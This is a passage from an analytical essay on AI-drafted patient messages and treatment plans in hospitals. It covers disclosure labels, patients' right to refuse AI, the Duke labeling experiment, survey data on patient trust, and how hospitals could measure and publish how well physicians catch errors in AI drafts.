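Stein and colleagues reply that AI differs from a colleague because its reasoning is hard to explain, the evidence for its benefits is uneven, and it usually prompts an action rather than just informing. Clinicians also tend to receive its advice without asking for it, which seems especially important for drafts. A surgeon picks a suture to carry out a decision she has already made, whereas a draft plan arrives before the oncologist has decided. In the Mass General Brigham study, when cancer physicians edited AI drafts, their replies stayed closer to the drafts than to what they wrote unaided.

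The argument therefore works for the refill if the physician checked the medicine and would have written much the same sentence herself. It could also work for a cancer plan if the oncologist had formed her own plan before opening the draft. It fails if she adopted a plan she would not have thought of and can't defend.

The case for telling the woman with cancer about the software's part is much stronger than the case for silence, and a label isn't enough. Her oncologist could say, "The software suggested chemotherapy before surgery, and I agree because the tumor is close to the chest wall." This takes ten seconds and gives her a reason she can question. It also tests the review, since an oncologist who can't give a reason hasn't really judged the plan. It is debatable whether the hospital has a duty to disclose the software's part in the refill, but a short automatic label takes so little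 effort that the hospital might as well include it.

### Refusing the AI

Patients seem to value being told about AI more than being able to refuse it, although the information is more useful to those who can refuse. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advisers in New Jersey gave an average of 4.48 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, and 3.33 to a right to opt out. The group was small, well educated and almost entirely White, so other patients may feel differently. Neither California's notice nor Texas's gives patients a right to refuse.

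Stein and colleagues propose three levels of patient choice, based on a tool's risk. Low-risk tools need only a written notice. For intermediate-risk tools, such as software that records the visit, the hospital should ask the patient to agree. High-risk tools require informed consent, including a discussion of risks and alternatives. A tool also counts as high-risk if clinicians are very likely to accept its output uncritically, because their oversight is then only nominal. By that standard, a hospital whose reviewers miss most serious errors might need informed consent for its AI treatment plans, even though a physician signs every one.

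Letting patients refuse AI-drafted messages would cost hospitals little staff time. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft replies to 10,000 messages, and 5% of them come from patients who have opted out. If clinicians would have used a fifth of those 500 drafts and saved 20 seconds on each, the hospital would lose about 33 minutes of staff time. The technical work is harder, because the record system has to stop drafts from appearing for those patients.

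Refusing AI can put patients at a disadvantage when it controls access to care. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a refusal when a reasonable alternative exists, without unjustifiably delaying care or making it worse. MacDonald could have declined to type to Care Connect's agent, but she had no quick alternative. A real opt-out would let patients like her give their history to a nurse or directly to the physician on the video call. Those visits would take longer, so the hospital group would have to decide how many fewer patients its physicians could see.

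## What raises or lowers patients' trust

A patient who knows that software drafted her treatment plan must still decide whether to follow it. She may trust the plan because it is clear and fits her symptoms, or because she trusts the physician who signed it. She may also believe that the hospital chooses its software carefully, or that the software is good at medicine. Someone who would never take medical advice from a chatbot may follow the same advice from a physician she has known for ten years.

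A patient can lose trust in the messages she receives but still trust her physician, or the reverse. If she spots a wrong dose and her physician corrects it within the hour, she may doubt the next message but think no less of the physician. She may doubt the physician, however, if she learns after a year that AI wrote the messages the physician signed, even if every message was right. Patients' stated trust can also differ from their behavior, such as whether they take the medicine, have the blood test or use the service again.

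### The Duke experiment

Before Cavalier and colleagues asked Duke's patient advisers to rank labels, they ran an experiment that separated the effect of a reply's wording from that of its label. In late 2023 they sent surveys to 2,511 advisers, and 1,455 answered. Each participant received three surveys over three weeks, each describing a patient's message and the reply. The messages concerned a routine refill request, a medicine's side effect, and a scan that might show cancer.

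The researchers had two replies to each message, one written by physicians in their usual style and one by GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. Physicians checked the GPT-3.5 reply for accuracy and changed very little. Participants saw a reply with a note saying that a clinician or AI had written it, or with no note. The three messages, two replies to each and three kinds of labeling made 18 versions, which the researchers assigned at random. Some labels were deliberately false, so a participant might read a physician's reply labeled as AI-written.

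| What participants saw | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Text written by AI | 85.0% |
| Text written by physicians | 75.6% |
| Label naming a clinician | 82.0% |
| No label | 81.0% |
| Label naming AI | 78.0% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AI's text 0.30 points higher for satisfaction, 0.28 higher for usefulness and 0.43 higher for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, which probably helped. But satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the label named AI than when it named a clinician, and 0.09 points lower than with no label. A 0.13-point drop is equivalent to 13 in 100 people lowering their rating by one point and the rest keeping theirs the same.

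The wording therefore mattered more than the label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who wrote the text, so the two effects can be roughly added. An honestly labeled AI reply would then score about 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled physician's reply.

The result for the wording is less secure than the result for the label because it depends on only six texts. Physicians who write warmer replies than Duke's might close the gap. The participants were also volunteers judging imaginary messages. Their median age was 57, and about 80% of those whose education the hospital knew had a degree. People who are ill and waiting for a scan result may react differently.

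The experiment also had no label for the usual arrangement, in which AI drafts a reply and a clinician approves it, so it did not test how the label Duke later chose affects satisfaction.

### Honesty and satisfaction

By the figures in the table, adding an AI label leaves about three more patients in 100 less than satisfied. A hospital manager could take this as a reason not to tell patients about AI, but Cavalier and colleagues consider the difference small and argue that satisfaction isn't the only thing that matters. They also mention letting each patient choose whether to be told, which they consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

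Leaving AI-drafted replies unlabeled may also help less than it seems to. Participants were about as satisfied with unlabeled replies as with replies labeled as a clinician's, which suggests that they assume a person wrote the message unless told otherwise. Part of their satisfaction would then depend on a mistake, which a patient could later discover from a news report or a nurse. The experiment measured only immediate reactions. A later discovery could well lower satisfaction by more than 0.09 points, because it would give the patient a reason to doubt her physician as well as the message.

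Physicians had checked every AI reply in the experiment for accuracy, so the AI label had little chance to help patients. In real use, some drafts are wrong. If a woman with a urinary infection and new back pain receives a reply that ignores the pain, an AI label might make her slightly less satisfied and more likely to phone, which the hospital should welcome.

A better experiment would include some replies that miss a warning sign and ask participants what they would do next. If 20% would phone the clinic without a label and 30% with one, 10 more in every 100 patients who received a faulty reply would call because of the label. The experiment should also measure how many people would ignore good advice when it is labelled, since that risk is the strongest practical argument against labels.

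Participants did not react more strongly to an AI label on the cancer message than on the refill message. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people had not yet formed detailed views on where AI should be used, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. More recent surveys suggest that people do care which tasks AI is used for. For example, TechTarget's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* summarizes an October 2026 report in which patients were receptive to AI-drafted messages but wanted their clinician involved in messages about their symptoms.

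### What people say they would accept

Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, describes a Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, published in November 2026. It found that 56% would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% would be comfortable without a doctor's review. The survey also asked about two specific tasks:

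| Who decides | Reviewing X-rays and other images | Choosing medicines |
|---|---|---|
| AI, and a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor, with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Respondents were about equally comfortable whether the AI decided and a doctor could overrule it, or the doctor decided with some help from the AI. In the second arrangement the doctor has to form her own view, while in the first she can let the AI's decision stand without forming one. Many respondents may have noticed only that a doctor was involved. The first arrangement also includes a physician who approves a plan after five seconds, since she could have overruled the AI.

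It is unclear whether people are becoming more comfortable with AI in health care. Vaidya's *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (2026) reports that they are, based on the Gallup survey. But HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that in surveys for Ohio State University, the share of people open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026.

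Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 60% would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable. The share who were uncomfortable was also 60% in December 2022, when Pew asked a slightly different question, according to CNN's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds* (2023). Hospitals began using far more AI between the two surveys, but nearly half of adults don't know whether it has been used in their care, so many aren't aware of any experience with it that could change their minds.

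Question wording probably explains some of the difference between Pew's and Gallup's results, because Pew asked about comfort without mentioning that a doctor could override the AI. When Pew did mention a human's final review, 47% were open to AI making a diagnosis, and another 3% were open to it without review. Only 30% were comfortable with their own doctor using AI, so at least a fifth of adults must be open to an AI diagnosis in principle but not comfortable with it in their own care.

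When Pew also asked about prescription refills, only 17% were open to AI ordering them on its own, while 53% wanted a human to do a final review and 21% didn't want AI involved at all. Doctronic's third phase in Utah, in which physicians check 5 to 10% of renewals afterwards, is closer to the option that 17% accepted. But patients who choose the service may be much keener on it than the average adult.

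Gallup also surveyed 1,007 clinicians, and 36% thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI making decisions that a doctor could override. That is a share of clinicians, so it isn't directly comparable with the 56% of patients who said they were comfortable, though Thompson calls the difference a gap of 20 percentage points. Because 56% is a slim majority, a clinician whose patients are warier than average would be right to doubt that most of them are comfortable.

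### Differences between patients

Comfort with doctors using AI varies widely by income. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Men were more comfortable than women (36% versus 24%), and people with a postgraduate degree were more comfortable than those with a high school education or less (41% versus 25%).

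The income gap matters for services meant to reach people who struggle to get care. If many of those people have low incomes, the hospital is offering AI to the patients who are least comfortable with it and have the fewest alternatives. The responses of Duke's well-educated volunteers are weak evidence of how these patients will react.

Young adults have become more pessimistic about AI in health care. In 2022, 44% of adults under 30 told Pew that AI would improve patients' health and 29% that it would worsen it; by 2026, the figures were 31% and 45%. Adults over 65 became more optimistic. However, a 2025 survey by Philips, which sells medical technology, found that patients over 45 were less optimistic than patients in general, according to TechTarget's *Docs say AI can improve healthcare, but do patients agree?*. Hospitals should therefore be cautious about assuming that either age group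 will welcome software that drafts treatment plans.

Most people want to know when AI is involved, even in routine tasks. *Patients want a say over AI in their care* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that 72% of respondents to a Pew survey said it was extremely or very important for their provider to tell them when AI is used. 81% wanted to be told if AI was used in a diagnosis, 64% in a refill and 56% in scheduling. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to be told about AI in tasks that directly shape medical decisions.

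In the same Pew Research Center survey, 63% also wanted more say over whether their care involves AI, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had. TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps* reports that in a 2025 poll of 1,500 adults for Sacred Heart University, 88% wanted disclosure and 83% wanted a right to opt out. The advisers in New Jersey, who cared much less about opting out than about being informed, may therefore be unusual. But people can endorse a right in a poll without giving anything up, and far fewer than 83% might use it if refusing meant waiting two more weeks for an appointment.

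### The hospital and the messenger

Most patients also expect their health system to have approved the AI tools their doctor uses for clinical decisions. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to clinicians, puts the share at 81% in *Do patients trust AI in healthcare enough to use it?* In September 2026, TechTarget summarized a report under the headline that 72% of health organizations deploy AI without IT approval. Some of those tools may have nothing to do with treatment, and IT departments check security more than medical quality, but the two figures suggest that some patients are relying on a check that did not happen.

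In a Pew survey, 51% of adults said AI would make patients' health information less secure. The survey also found that 47% thought it would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while only 10% thought it would improve it. Patients who think AI will leak their data or leave their physicians with less time for them could lose trust in a hospital even if its software is excellent. Foluke Omosun, a researcher at Sacred Heart, says people support the technology but distrust the systems and institutions behind it.

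The Philips survey also found that patients were most receptive to hearing about AI in their care from their doctors (79%) and nurses (72%). But clinicians may not be prepared to explain it. In Gallup's survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI at work in the past year, but only 20% had any formal training in it. A physician who can't explain what the software does, or how often it is wrong, could add to a patient's worry. Before a hospital adds a label to its messages, it should give its clinicians short, accurate answers to the questions the label will prompt.

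### What patients do

People often use AI that they don't fully trust. In a Gallup survey that West Health reported in April 2026, only 4% of adults who had recently used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, and 11% thought it had given them unsafe advice. These people used AI on their own, with no physician to approve the answers, but the patients who chatted with AMIE in Boston had similarly mixed views. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy, though most would happily use it again, and their general attitudes to AI improved after the chat.

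Repeat use can be a misleading measure of trust. Some Care Connect patients who already have a physician regularly return to the service, which suggests that they are satisfied with it. But they may trust the physician on the video call and tolerate the AI interview to get a next-day appointment. Tammy MacDonald, who faced a wait of up to two years elsewhere, might have come back even if she disliked the service.

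Refusals and complaints would be more revealing, but neither Care Connect nor Doctronic appears to have published figures for them. Hospitals could count several other things that their records already contain:

- how often patients fill the prescription or have the test that the plan recommends
- how often they write or phone again about the same problem within three days
- how often they ask for a human clinician during an AI interview, and how many abandon it halfway

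If the law allows it, a hospital could also test labels on real messages by randomly assigning patients to receive labeled or unlabeled replies, all equally well reviewed, and comparing how many in each group follow the advice. Suppose 70% of patients have the recommended blood test when the reply has no label. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 67%, the hospital would need nearly 4,000 patients in each group, which a large hospital system could reach fairly quickly. Independent clinicians should also rate the advice, since following it is a good outcome only if the advice is sound.

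### Whether trust in the review is warranted

Many patients accept AI on the condition that a physician is involved, but they can't see what the physician did. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals both label their messages "AI drafted this message. Dr. T. read and approved it." At the first, 5 of every 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 2 reach patients. At the second, 50 of every 1,000 contain a harmful error and reviewers catch 20%, so 40 reach patients. Patients have much better reason to trust the first hospital, but they can't tell the two apart from the label.

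One reply is that patients can't check most of what keeps them safe. Patients don't ask to see sterilization records for surgical instruments, but they can reasonably trust the instruments because trained people check the sterilizer and outside inspectors check the hospital. By the same reasoning, a patient can trust her physician's review of an AI draft without watching it if someone independent regularly tests how well physicians review drafts.

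Independent tests of AI drafting systems could in principle give patients a reason to trust them, but such tests seem to be rare. Utah has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic. For most hospital drafting systems, patients have to rely on the physician's license and the hospital's reputation. A license shows that the physician is trained and that a board can discipline her, but not that she read the draft or would have noticed a missing blood test. In simulations, physicians have missed most of the serious errors that researchers planted.

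Patients can also trust a plan that nobody has checked. They trust it because a physician approved it, but the physician approved it quickly because she trusts the software. If the software is good, patients will usually be fine, but they will wrongly believe that the physician's review kept them safe. They will then have no reason to become more careful when an update makes the software worse.

New rules could increase patients' trust without improving their safety. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* lists human oversight as one of the most common subjects of the AI measures that 30 state legislatures passed in 2026. Gallup's results suggest that just the promise of a doctor who can override the AI reassures many people. A law that requires only this promise might win their trust even if reviewers catch no more errors than before. The American Medical Association's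 October framework for AI agents addresses more useful questions, including what evidence supports a system and who is accountable for its results, but it is voluntary and sets no requirements.

### What a hospital could publish

Hospitals could help patients, or people acting for them, judge how well clinicians review AI drafts. The number that matters most to patients is how many approved messages or plans still contain a serious error, compared with the same number for work that clinicians did without AI. For example, a hospital might publish, "Independent clinicians reread 1,000 approved AI drafts and found a serious error in 4. They also reread 1,000 messages that clinicians wrote themselves and found a serious error in 6."

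A sample of that size is too small to show which kind of message is safer. Finding 4 errors in 1,000 messages is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 10 per 1,000, and finding 6 is compatible with about 2 to 13. Distinguishing a rate of 4 from a rate of 6 would take roughly 20,000 messages of each kind, so hospitals would need to pool their results. The smaller sample could still distinguish a hospital where 4 errors per 1,000 reach patients from one where 40 do, and patients probably care most about that difference.

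To show whether physician review works, the hospital could publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the number of drafts a clinician reviews in a shift. It should also give the date of the last test and say whether the software has changed since. Average reading time would be less useful, because publishing it would encourage physicians to leave drafts open without reading them.

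Few patients would read these numbers, just as few clinicians read model cards. Journalists, insurers and patients' groups might, and a hospital that knows they are reading has a reason to improve. Patients would find an outside certificate easier to use. TechTarget reports that in August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health became the first health system to earn a certification for responsible use of AI from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. But if the inspectors looked only at committees and written policies, patients can conclude little from the certificate about whether a physician would catch a wrong dose.

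The biggest obstacle to publishing how many planted errors reviewers catch is that honest hospitals could suffer for it. A hospital that reports catching only half will look worse than one that has never tested its reviewers, even if the untested reviewers catch only a quarter. Few hospitals will volunteer for that comparison. A state, an accreditor or a large insurer could solve the problem by requiring the same test from every hospital that puts a clinician's name on AI drafts.
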